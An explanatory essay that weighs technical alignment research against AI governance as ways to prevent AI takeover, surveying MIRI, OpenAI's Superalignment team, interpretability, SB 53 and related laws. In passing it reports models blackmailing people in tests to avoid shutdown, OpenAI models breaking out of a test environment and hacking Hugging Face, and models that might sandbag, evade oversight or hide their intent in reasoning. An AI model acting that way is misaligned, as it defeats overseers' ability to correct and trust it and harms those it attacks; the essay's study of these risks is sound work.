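# Is technical alignment research a surer bet than AI governance?

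## The argument for preferring technical work

Technical alignment research and AI governance are two of the main ways people try to reduce the danger from advanced AI. Technical alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including understanding and testing those systems. AI governance means the laws, treaties, standards and company rules that determine which AI systems companies build and use, and on what conditions, as well as the political work of getting those rules adopted. People who take the danger seriously have argued for years about which is the better use of an additional grant or career.

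Most of them are worried about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control against human wishes and people cannot reverse it. The worry centres on superhuman systems, which outperform the best people at most intellectual work, so people cannot simply check their output. When GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model, TIME gave the example of a chief executive asking it how to maximise profits. She could probably tell whether its answer would bankrupt the company, but a much more capable system's answer might be too complex for her to judge.

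### One example of each kind of work

*Alignment is not solved* (2026), by Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, a developer of frontier AI models, describes recent work to stop models from blackmailing people. Several models of early 2025 had gone through heavy reinforcement learning (training by reward), and most of them would blackmail people in test scenarios to prevent their own shutdown. To counter this, Leike's team prepared examples for the model to imitate, situations for further reinforcement learning, and artificial data for the reward model that scores its answers. Leike, reporting on his own company's product, says the blackmail rate fell to "essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and stayed there. For alignment more broadly, his team relies on an AI auditor that tries to provoke misbehaviour and a second AI that judges the result. He calls this method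 very imperfect but the best available.

Anthropic also provides an example of governance. The original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to them. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, but these laws contain binding rules, which developers can be penalised for breaking. The dispute over governance is mostly about binding rules.

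### The four premises

The argument for preferring technical work has four steps and a conclusion.

1. AI policy is unlikely to produce adequate binding rules in time.
2. Alignment research is likelier to succeed in time.
3. Developers will use a solution once it exists.
4. Effort should go where success is likelier.

So effort should go to alignment research.

People seldom set out all four together. A reader's comment on Jason Green-Lowe's *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), a LessWrong post, gives a short version. The commenter notes that several AI companies already spend money on alignment, that safe AI sells better than unsafe AI, and that shareholders gain nothing if they are all dead. They argue that the leading companies will adopt a solution to alignment if its alignment tax (the extra cost, delay or lost performance a developer accepts to make a system safe) is not too high.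 To many people, the commenter adds, this looks like "a more plausible bet" than out-lobbying an industry that will be raising hundreds of billions of dollars.

Most of the reasons in that comment concern adoption and the industry's money. The commenter only supposes that researchers can solve alignment in time. The argument also does not seem conclusive to the commenter, who would fund both kinds of work, partly because few people have the talent for both and partly because returns diminish. Even so, the comment states the intuition clearly, and each premise has stronger support elsewhere.

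**Policy will probably be too late.** Anthropic made a version of this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026), observing that government action on AI safety had moved slowly through three years of rapid advances and that policy had shifted toward competitiveness. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, but its measures, such as internal and external safety auditors, are largely voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

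*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the midterms by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and that an NBC exit poll found AI and data centres were a major consideration for more than half of voters. Senator Maria Cantwell, in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. But most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, Trump keeps his veto until January 2029, and Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxation. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* concludes that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle. Whether that is too late depends on one's timeline, an estimate of when AI systems will reach a stated level, such as automating AI research.

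**Alignment research has better odds.** Leike also makes the most optimistic recent case from inside a laboratory. In his team's audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned than the Claude models of four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 was better again in November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved over about the same period. He concludes that simple interventions work well on current models. He also concludes that researchers can rely on a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, provided they can trust it to do the work, instead of aligning a superintelligence directly. They can check that model's work because alignment research is their own field. If people could in principle work out how to align a superintelligence, he reasons, a human-level automated researcher could as well. Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code, and in an informal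 poll the alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools.

Leike heavily qualifies his optimism. He says today's alignment work is on "easy mode" because current models are not really superhuman, and he regards the superhuman case as unsolved. He also doesn't compare alignment research with policy, so anyone who uses his optimism to support the argument has to make that comparison separately. Green-Lowe views the prospect of AI agents doing alignment research differently, arguing that nobody can know in advance that this research will arrive in time, or that agents smarter than their overseers are telling the truth.

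Another argument for technical work is that companies will adopt alignment solutions because doing so helps them compete. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), Will Rinehart responds to the worry that competition pushes AI companies to skimp on testing. He thinks the pressure to release new models has also given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* combines this idea with pessimism about policy. It starts from a remark by David Sacks, the investor whom Trump made his AI adviser, that halting AI would be like "ordering the tides to stop". On this view, alignment research is probably a source of competitive advantage, and the fear of an alignment tax is misplaced.

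The most interesting support comes from Green-Lowe, because he is a policy advocate. He introduces himself as executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which tries to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation. He nevertheless agrees that industry will adopt most good technical safety ideas on its own soon after somebody invents them. Engineers and their managers want systems that follow instructions reliably but lack the knowledge to build them. Once one team finds a useful method, its inventors want the credit and everyone else wants to keep up.

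Policy ideas do not spread this way, in his view, for two reasons: some parties expect to lose from any rule worth having and will fight it, and legislators have little attention to spare. Green-Lowe imagines a congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with some 20 topics and 25 proposals per topic. That leaves one hour a year per proposal, and in practice perhaps 20 or 30 minutes. He argues in *An Activist View of AI Governance* that policy ideas without dedicated advocates have almost no chance against political opposition and inertia.

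A supporter of technical work can take this as an admission that policy is harder. Green-Lowe takes it as a reason to hire advocates. He estimates that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and thinks the ratio is backwards. His argument is about how to divide effort within governance, as he explained to the commenter, who agreed after reading his earlier post. Others reject even the premise he grants. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that companies under competitive pressure don't use basic, well-known safety practices.

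**Effort should go to the work most likely to succeed.** Hardly anyone argues for this premise, perhaps because it sounds like common sense. But it is separate from the claim that alignment research is likelier to succeed. Someone could accept that claim and still put the next dollar into policy, for instance because fewer people work on it or because success there would matter more.

People can also accept one premise and doubt another, as an early public debate between Richard Ngo and Ben Pace showed in 2018. They debated whether people worried about AI should go into policy, and Ngo wrote up the disagreement in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*. Pace was sceptical about policy even though he thought a technical solution improbable. He expected developers to implement one well if it was found. Ngo thought a technical solution probable, but expected most solutions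 to need careful oversight, and put the chance of getting that oversight at "maybe 50-50".

Pace preferred to stay out of policy even though he was more pessimistic about research than Ngo. His reason was that small groups have most of their impact through a few extreme successes, and he thought policy was a poor place to look for them. Ngo answered that governments have a great deal of leverage and that a single new law can be an extreme success. He added that a crisis could suddenly make officials listen to people who had prepared ideas beforehand.

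### The same pessimism, the opposite conclusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that turned to the alignment problem around 2003, agrees that policy will probably fail but chose it anyway. For most of its history, MIRI saw more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, although researchers had made little progress. In 2020 it said that its main research push, begun in 2017, had "largely failed". In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. He wrote that such efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

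MIRI accepts that effort should go where the odds of success are better, but it disagrees with the argument for technical work about what those odds are. It gives two reasons for having changed its mind. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about politics, though from a very low base. Policymakers and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously in 2023 than MIRI had predicted, and at a forum in the US Senate the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking those present for their probability of doom.

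MIRI wants an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand it much better, which is far more drastic than a safety standard. Failing that, it wants governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. It still funds alignment research, but doubts that this research will succeed in time unless policy slows AI development. In its December 2024 year-end update, MIRI put this more starkly, calling an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely without an international government effort to suspend frontier AI research.

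The footnotes to MIRI's strategy update include a dissent by Lisa Thiergart, whom the *April 2024 Newsletter* introduces as MIRI's research manager. She accepted a short-term push on policy, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She expected more from influencing decision makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus on the risks than from substantial regulation within one to three years. The research she had in mind was largely technical work to support regulators, such as finding out which measurements a safety standard could rest on, so her position does not fit neatly on either side.

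Another footnote gives a more pessimistic view of research than the update as a whole. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, both held that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability and should first find ways to make people smarter.

A reader of the update objected that past failures to solve alignment are weak evidence that the problem can't be solved. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original lines of attack, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. Conceptual breakthroughs in physics and biology have also sometimes come suddenly. The reader thought a solution within ten years was possible and wanted more people to develop their own approaches. In the same discussion, a defender of MIRI's position wrote that they felt comfortable relying on the premise that nobody will solve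 alignment in time, but that without it they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

### Where each premise comes up

- **Policy will not produce adequate binding rules in time.** "What AI governance has delivered by the same measure" holds the main evidence. What would make a rule "adequate" is a matter for "What counts as success on each side", and how much time remains for "Short timelines and both kinds of work".
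- **Alignment research is likelier to succeed in time.** The same two sections on success and on timelines bear on this premise. So do "What alignment research programmes promised and delivered" and "Whether methods will hold for superhuman systems", a problem that researchers call transfer: whether a method that works on today's models still works on much more capable ones. "Numerical estimates of success" sets the odds that people have given for each side next to each other.
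- **Developers will use a solution once it exists.** This is the subject of "Whether the two bets depend on each other". Older cases, in which a safety method existed and companies did or did not take it up, are in "Technical fixes and regulation in the history of dangerous technologies".
- **Effort should go where success is likelier.** One difficulty is backfire, when an effort to reduce risk ends up increasing it, and "How each kind of work can make things worse" deals with that. "Whether the likelier success is the right choice" brings in two other quantities. One is tractability, how much of a problem a given increase in effort solves, which differs from the chance of solving it outright. The other is marginal effect, the difference that the next dollar or the next person makes, given what others already do.

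The conclusion itself, that effort should go to alignment research, is left for "What the comparison supports".

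## What counts as success on each side

In the argument for preferring technical work, the standard for success is stricter for policy than for research. One premise is that governments won't produce adequate binding rules in time, so weak, voluntary or late rules don't count. The other is that alignment research is likelier to succeed, with no definition of success. A supporter can therefore credit research with Anthropic's training against blackmail, which improved scores on the company's own tests. The same supporter can give policy no credit for California's SB 53 because that law wouldn't prevent an AI takeover, although better test scores wouldn't prevent one either.

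Part of the reason is that some research produces results people can count. In *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a LessWrong contributor separates making today's products do roughly what users ask from making superhuman systems safe. The contributor argues that product work attracts more people and money because it suits the skills AI companies already have, gives quick feedback from experiments, makes money, and lets funders see who is making progress. The contributor thinks news of this progress has given much of the field a false sense of security. Governance has few results of this kind, since no test measures progress on a bill in committee.

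The double standard can also favour governance. A governance advocate can correctly point out that nobody has solved alignment for superintelligence, then count SB 53 as a victory even though it is mainly a disclosure law. MIRI applies the strict test to both sides, which is partly why it is pessimistic about both.

### What people mean by "solved"

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith remarks that people often don't really know what the alignment problem is. People use "solved" in at least three senses.

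The weakest standard of success for alignment research is that today's models behave acceptably. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks this is going well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he calls most current models "pretty well aligned". He finds it a close call between the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after long reflection and those a median human would reach, and would probably pick Claude's, but he remains very worried about future models. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso is more relaxed. He says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that he quit his AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work, since he expects current strategies to be enough.

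A more demanding meaning of success is that people can trust a human-level system to do alignment research. This is Leike's goal, and he wants to trust the system's research more than his own team's. He admits in *Alignment is not solved* that his team made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clean way to mark the answer, and that automated alignment research is one of them. He doesn't think this has to block the plan, because researchers can already measure progress in several areas of alignment. A reader of his essay objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Hubinger supports the plan but warns that aligning the automated researcher might require solving some of the hard problems.

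The most demanding meaning of success is that superhuman systems stay safe. Carlsmith says someone solves the problem if they build superintelligent agents, avoid losing control to them, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and can safely get the agents to use their main beneficial abilities. He deliberately leaves out stricter conditions, such as requiring safety to extend to the most powerful systems possible, keep pace with reckless competitors, or last forever.

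Carlsmith also describes two ways to prevent failure without solving the problem. People could "avoid" it by not building superintelligent agents, or "handle" it by building them but never becoming able to use their main abilities safely. A treaty that halts development would avoid the problem, so a policy success can replace a research success. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, rejects the whole goal of alignment, partly because he thinks human values are not stable enough to define it.

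### When progress on one meaning is a setback on another

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three ideals that researchers call alignment and argue that some of them compete. "Task reliability" means that an AI does what its developers and users want. "Social judiciousness" means that it doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends, such as discrimination or polarisation. "Takeover avoidance" means that it doesn't pursue harmful aims of its own. Technical alignment research, as people usually define it, is closest to task reliability, but most people in this debate care about the research because they want to avoid takeover.

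Reducing hallucination, when a model states falsehoods as fact, helps users and limits misinformation, for example. It also makes the model more competent, which someone worried about takeover may not want without specific countermeasures. A model that better understands its own situation, including whether it is being tested, could evade oversight or deliberately do badly on a test.

Another example is when developers train a model to keep its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) inoffensive. Users then see nothing objectionable, but the training may leave the bad behaviour in place and teach the model to hide its intent, so overseers would lose a warning sign.

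Some of these examples are better supported than others. The clearest measured conflict is between reliability on set tasks and avoiding unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models hallucinated more than its earlier GPT-4.5, and Jha and colleagues suggest that raising scores on mathematics can have this side effect. But they have not measured whether fewer hallucinations make a model better at scheming, which they leave to future research. Leike reports a case in which two goals went together. His team found that one dataset was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being in a test and removed it, and the finished model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned.

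Jha and colleagues anticipate the objection that the ideals agree well enough in practice. They accept that some methods, such as filtering training data and letting outsiders test models, serve several ideals. But they say that anyone who claims broad agreement has to argue for it, and that they have found no such argument in print. Their few examples show that conflicts occur, but not how often. Still, a claim of progress on alignment means little until the person making it says which kind of alignment they mean.

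The same vagueness appears in law. The EU AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent", but Jha and colleagues point out that its auditing provisions don't distinguish between the different ideals. An auditor could check a model for demographic bias when the worry is that it might copy itself, or the other way round.

### What people mean by a policy success

*AI governance needs a theory of victory*, another LessWrong post, recommends that people in governance name an "endgame", the state of affairs they want to reach, and a plausible strategy for reaching it. The candidate endgames differ from one another at least as much as the meanings of "solved" do.

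The most modest governance success is disclosure. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework every year. The law favours transparency over technical requirements, so it largely leaves developers to decide how much safety is enough. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. SB 53 is still binding, so what a rule requires of developers matters too.

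A stronger kind of success is an enforceable duty to meet a safety standard. California's government proposed one on 18 November 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Its recommendations include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

Two days earlier the state had sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, which are general legal grounds that predate frontier AI. So a government can sometimes enforce a duty that wasn't written for AI, but only after something has gone wrong and only if a court agrees.

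Some people want governments to have a power like MIRI's "off switch" to stop a dangerous project. Others want an international limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states block superintelligence until people can develop it safely. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, finds that no international institution has yet made substantial progress on global AI governance and that most lack the means to enforce it.

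### A five-step scale for both

Comparing research with policy requires asking the same questions of each. The scale below was made for this comparison, and none of the works named here uses it.

| Step | Alignment research | AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An idea exists | Someone describes a method | Someone describes a rule |
| 2. Someone shows that it works, or formally proposes it | Experiments on real models support the method | A legislator, government or company puts forward a text |
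| 3. Someone adopts it | A developer uses the method on a released model | A legislature enacts the rule, or states or companies commit to it |
| 4. It changes what frontier developers do | Leading developers generally train, test or release models differently because of it | Leading developers do the same, or drop a project, because of it |
| 5. It holds for superhuman systems | The method works even when people cannot check the output | The rule still constrains developers, and officials can tell whether they comply |

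Step 2 is a little unfair to research, because an experiment provides evidence that a method works, while introducing a bill provides no evidence that the law would work.

Leike's work on blackmail easily passes the first three steps, because the changed training worked in tests and went into a released model. The evidence for step 4 is weaker. Anthropic changed its own practice, and Leike rates OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as about as well aligned as Claude Opus 4.5, but that doesn't show that OpenAI adopted the same method.

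The work has not reached step 5. Leike expects many current approaches to fail in the same way once people can't understand what a model is doing. Developers would then be trying to improve their score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Hubinger counts this sort of misbehaviour among the problems that are easy to detect. He writes that alignment would be at the trivial end of the range of difficulty if those were the only problems, but he thinks it could be closer to the Apollo programme.

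SB 53 gets about as far. The idea came partly from the companies' own safety policies and partly from an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened. Newsom vetoed its more ambitious predecessor, SB 1047, so that bill never got past step 2. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, which is step 3.

The law's effect on what developers do is harder to see, because several had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Its definition of catastrophic risk mentions AI systems that escape their developers' control or carry out serious cyberattacks on their own. Yet the law didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind it, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California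 to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). At step 5, a disclosure law has much the same weakness as Leike's audits, because it depends on people understanding what the developer reports.

Both examples therefore reach step 3 and part of step 4. A supporter of research could fairly add that the blackmail training did what its designers wanted, while SB 53 missed the first big incident after it took effect. An international halt, by contrast, is still an idea that no government backs, and step 3 would be extremely hard. But if states did adopt and enforce one, step 5 would be easier than it is for a training method, because inspectors would have to find forbidden projects but not understand a superhuman system.

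Nobody can test step 5 directly for a training method. Carlsmith calls the difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". To check whether a powerful AI would turn down a real chance to take over, its developers would have to give it that chance, and they couldn't try again if it took over. He doesn't think this makes success impossible. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one, and engineers landed people on the moon without rehearsing the whole mission. Garriga-Alonso instead expects developers to fail many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth and he doesn't think any new model will gain a decisive advantage. Someone who agrees with him can treat steps 3 and 4 as good evidence about step 5.

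### A technique that only one company uses

If one company finds a method that keeps superhuman systems safe and its rivals ignore it, the method passes steps 3 and 5 but fails step 4. By Carlsmith's definition, the company has solved the alignment problem, but he warns that people could still lose control soon afterwards. The company might have too little power compared with its more reckless rivals, or its method might not keep up in a race.

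If the aim is to prevent an AI takeover, the fair score is the highest step with no gap below it, which here is step 3. The same rule applies to policy, so a strict national law that foreign developers ignore would also stop at step 3, even if it worked perfectly at home. The company's score understates its achievement, because, as Carlsmith notes, safe superintelligent systems could help it spread its safety methods, improve governance and deal with dangerous rivals. The scale records how far something has got, not its value, so a method that fails step 4 in this way could be worth far more than one that passes it but works only on today's models.

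The rivals' behaviour also affects how good a method has to be. In the discussion of *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, one reader argued that if everyone could download a superintelligent model and no government regulated it, the model would have to resist anyone who retrained it for dangerous research, and that this is probably infeasible. If governments watched for such projects as they do for nuclear weapons, a less robust model might be enough. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. On his view, research can reach step 5, but it needs policy to get past step 4.

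### Whether research deserves partial credit

Supporters of technical work can reply that scoring by steps overlooks the value of projects that never reach step 3. Such a project can still teach the next team what doesn't work, and its findings can't be repealed the way a law can. Hubinger makes a similar case for "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. He argues that even when this work doesn't show how to solve the hard problems, it produces evidence that they are real, which helps persuade others to invest in them. He also thinks that people who haven't worked on the hard problems themselves won't know what to ask of an automated researcher.

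This is a good reason to give research partial credit, and probably more than a failed bill deserves. But failed or weak policy also leaves something to build on. A narrower law followed the veto of SB 1047, so California had a statute to amend when OpenAI wanted stronger rules after the attack. For both research and policy, the value of partial results depends on someone using them while there is still time.

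If partial success counts, deciding where effort should go requires comparing how much each partial result reduces the danger, as well as the odds of success. Technical research could still be the better choice, but its supporters would need to show that its partial results are worth more than those of policy. Showing that research is more likely to succeed wouldn't be enough.

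## What alignment research programmes promised and delivered

Five programmes of alignment research are old enough to judge by their own goals. MIRI's theoretical work and OpenAI's Superalignment team focused on systems much smarter than people. Interpretability, alignment training and monitoring of written reasoning deal mostly with existing models.

### MIRI's theory and its 2017 programme

MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014. Nate Soares writes in MIRI's *2018 Update* that the aim was to clear up enough basic confusion for people to think clearly about the dangers of AI before the technology could cause a catastrophe. For example, he says that in 1700 even the best mathematicians were muddled about what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but students today aren't, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. MIRI thought people were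 similarly confused about ideas such as "optimisation". Its researchers didn't expect their mathematics to show anyone directly how to build a safe AI.

Much of the theory concerned how real agents differ from textbook ones. A textbook agent is separate from its environment, as a chess player is from the board. A real AI would be part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world, so it would have to reason about itself, and its parts might work against one another. One result, logical induction, gives a reasoner a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Soares calls it an interesting hint about how a real AI might reason, but not a full answer.

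MIRI also published forecasts of its own progress and graded them afterwards. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives Soares's scores for the public part of the work on a scale from 1 ("limited progress") to 5 ("sizable progress"), based on the largest result in each area.

| Area | 2015: forecast / result | 2016: forecast / result | 2017: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and related work (reasoning about unproved claims) | 3 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 2 |
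| Decision theory (how an agent should choose) | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (reasoning about a smarter agent) | 3 / 3 | 1 / 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance (staying correctable despite design mistakes) | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 1 |
| Value specification (giving an AI the right goals) | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 1 |

Five of the ten graded forecasts were exactly right, two were too low and three were too high. That seems a decent record for basic research, although Soares was grading his own team's work. But the three forecasts that were too high were all in error tolerance and value specification, the areas closest to making an AI do what people want. MIRI did better than it expected in the more abstract areas.

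By 2017 MIRI's senior staff thought that AI with general human-level abilities might come sooner than they had assumed, and they began new research directions. They kept this work private, partly to avoid accidentally speeding up AI development. The most ambitious part was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the process of many small automatic adjustments that companies use to train today's models. MIRI wanted a method that was about as widely applicable but produced systems people could understand from the start. It recruited software engineers to build test systems because, for the first time, it thought good engineers could speed up the work.

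In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research "to die soon", and that some hoped it would eventually open a way to all the basic problems of alignment. He admitted that most outsiders would probably see it as academic, and that the case for it was mostly abstract arguments with few demonstrations.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the programme had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main effort, partly because the work was going too slowly for the time they thought was left. Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory, and some staff still hoped to rescue the work. Lack of money probably wasn't the cause, since MIRI budgeted $1.75 million for 2016 and spent more than $7.4 million in 2020, though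 some of that paid for moving staff during the pandemic.

His verdict covered only the directions begun in 2017. MIRI continued to publish theory, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents and another for reasoners whose hypotheses don't include the true one, but it did much less research than before. Going into 2026, MIRI had a communications team and a governance team, and MIRI (2025) mentions "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" only in passing.

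This work is at step 1 of the five-step scale because MIRI described ideas but didn't back them with experiments on real models. A defender could say that the value of such theory lies in what it helps later researchers understand, and that it was never meant to advance along this scale. For example, MIRI claims some credit for early statements of the problem of building an AI that accepts correction.

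That defence works better for the published theory than for MIRI's 2017 research directions. MIRI kept the technical details private and couldn't say why the project had failed, so other researchers had less to learn from than they would from a failed bill, whose text is public.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach and treated aligning superintelligence as a machine-learning problem that it thought was tractable. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic. The team was to solve the core technical challenges within four years, which Leike said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) meant by mid-2027. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, spread over the four years.

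The company also set a demanding standard for success, which amounts to step 5. Solving the problem would include convincing both machine-learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that it had been solved.

The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work, an approach Leike still favours. It first had to find a way to train models on tasks too difficult for people to judge, partly by having AI systems help with the judging. It would then check the resulting model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internals, and test these checks on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The AI auditors that Leike's team now uses at Anthropic resemble that automated search.

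The team lasted a little over ten months. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to the promised share. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had ever defined the pledge, which could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

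Most of Kahn's sources thought the chip shortage had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. Sutskever left OpenAI two days before Leike announced his resignation, and the company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere. Fortune (2024) names eight more people who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

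In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, which puts that component at step 2, but the solution it had promised never got past step 1.

Ten months without the promised chips is weak evidence about whether the problem is solvable, so a supporter of technical work could fairly say that the project never had a proper trial. But any claim that alignment research is more likely to succeed has to account for the chance that researchers don't get what they need, just as a forecast about a bill accounts for the chance that a committee blocks it. The pledge of computing power was a voluntary commitment with no agreed way to measure it, and it failed for the reasons people give for distrusting voluntary commitments in policy.

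Parts of the goal survive at OpenAI. One current group studies how to supervise, constrain and correct increasingly intelligent systems, according to the job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*. Another, described in the advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science*, works on getting models to understand what users want, act on it and report honestly on what they did. OpenAI also had a "mission alignment" team from 2024, but its job was to promote the company's stated mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere early in 2026.

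OpenAI has also kept the idea of an automated researcher, with a new date. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it says it is making strong progress toward building one by March 2028, and that such a system could work on alignment as well. It gives no date for solving alignment and says it can't assume progress on safety will keep up. The four-year deadline has not yet passed. But in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

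### Interpretability

A model can give a good answer for a bad reason, and tests of its answers may not reveal this. Interpretability researchers try to detect such cases by examining the model's internal workings, the numbers it computes between receiving a question and answering it. In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, Anthropic's alignment team writes that it would like to know whether a model behaves well "for the right reason" and hopes to predict how it will behave in situations unlike those in its training.

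In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He had some grounds for hope, because in an exercise at Anthropic, several teams had found a flaw that another team had planted in a model, some of them with the help of interpretability tools.

Much of the field's hope at the time rested on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to break up a model's internal activity into separate features. Each feature is active only occasionally, and people can often say what it stands for, such as a particular city or programming language. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether these features help with a practical task, detecting user requests with harmful intent, including kinds of request that weren't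 in the training data. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the internal activity, did better, so the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Later in 2025 the team also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards choosing specific safety problems and using whatever method works on them.

The result counted against one tool more than against interpretability in general, since a probe also reads a model's internals. DeepMind published it, so other teams could change their plans too.

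Anthropic calls monitoring a model with probes a less ambitious alternative to understanding what the model is thinking. Models have difficulty controlling their internal activity, so a probe might catch something that a reader of the output would miss. But researchers seldom have real examples of the behaviour they fear, so they have to train probes on artificial examples and then find out whether the probes also work on real cases. Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" but wanted more work done before companies relied on probes in their products.

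Anthropic has continued its research on model internals, publishing work on "verbalizable representations" in July 2026. As the name suggests, these are internal states that a model could put into words, and they may be only part of what someone looking for hidden aims needs to see.

Interpretability as a whole is firmly at step 2 and partly at step 3, because Anthropic used interpretability tools in its pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using a tool in an audit is a long way from detecting most problems, and little time remains before Amodei's deadline. Pachocki compares the work to neuroscience, in that researchers can find out how small mechanisms in a model operate, but nobody can fully describe how the whole model behaves.

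### Training models to behave

Training has done the most to change the models people use. In the basic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and say which they prefer. The developer trains a reward model to predict those preferences, then trains the AI to give answers that score well.

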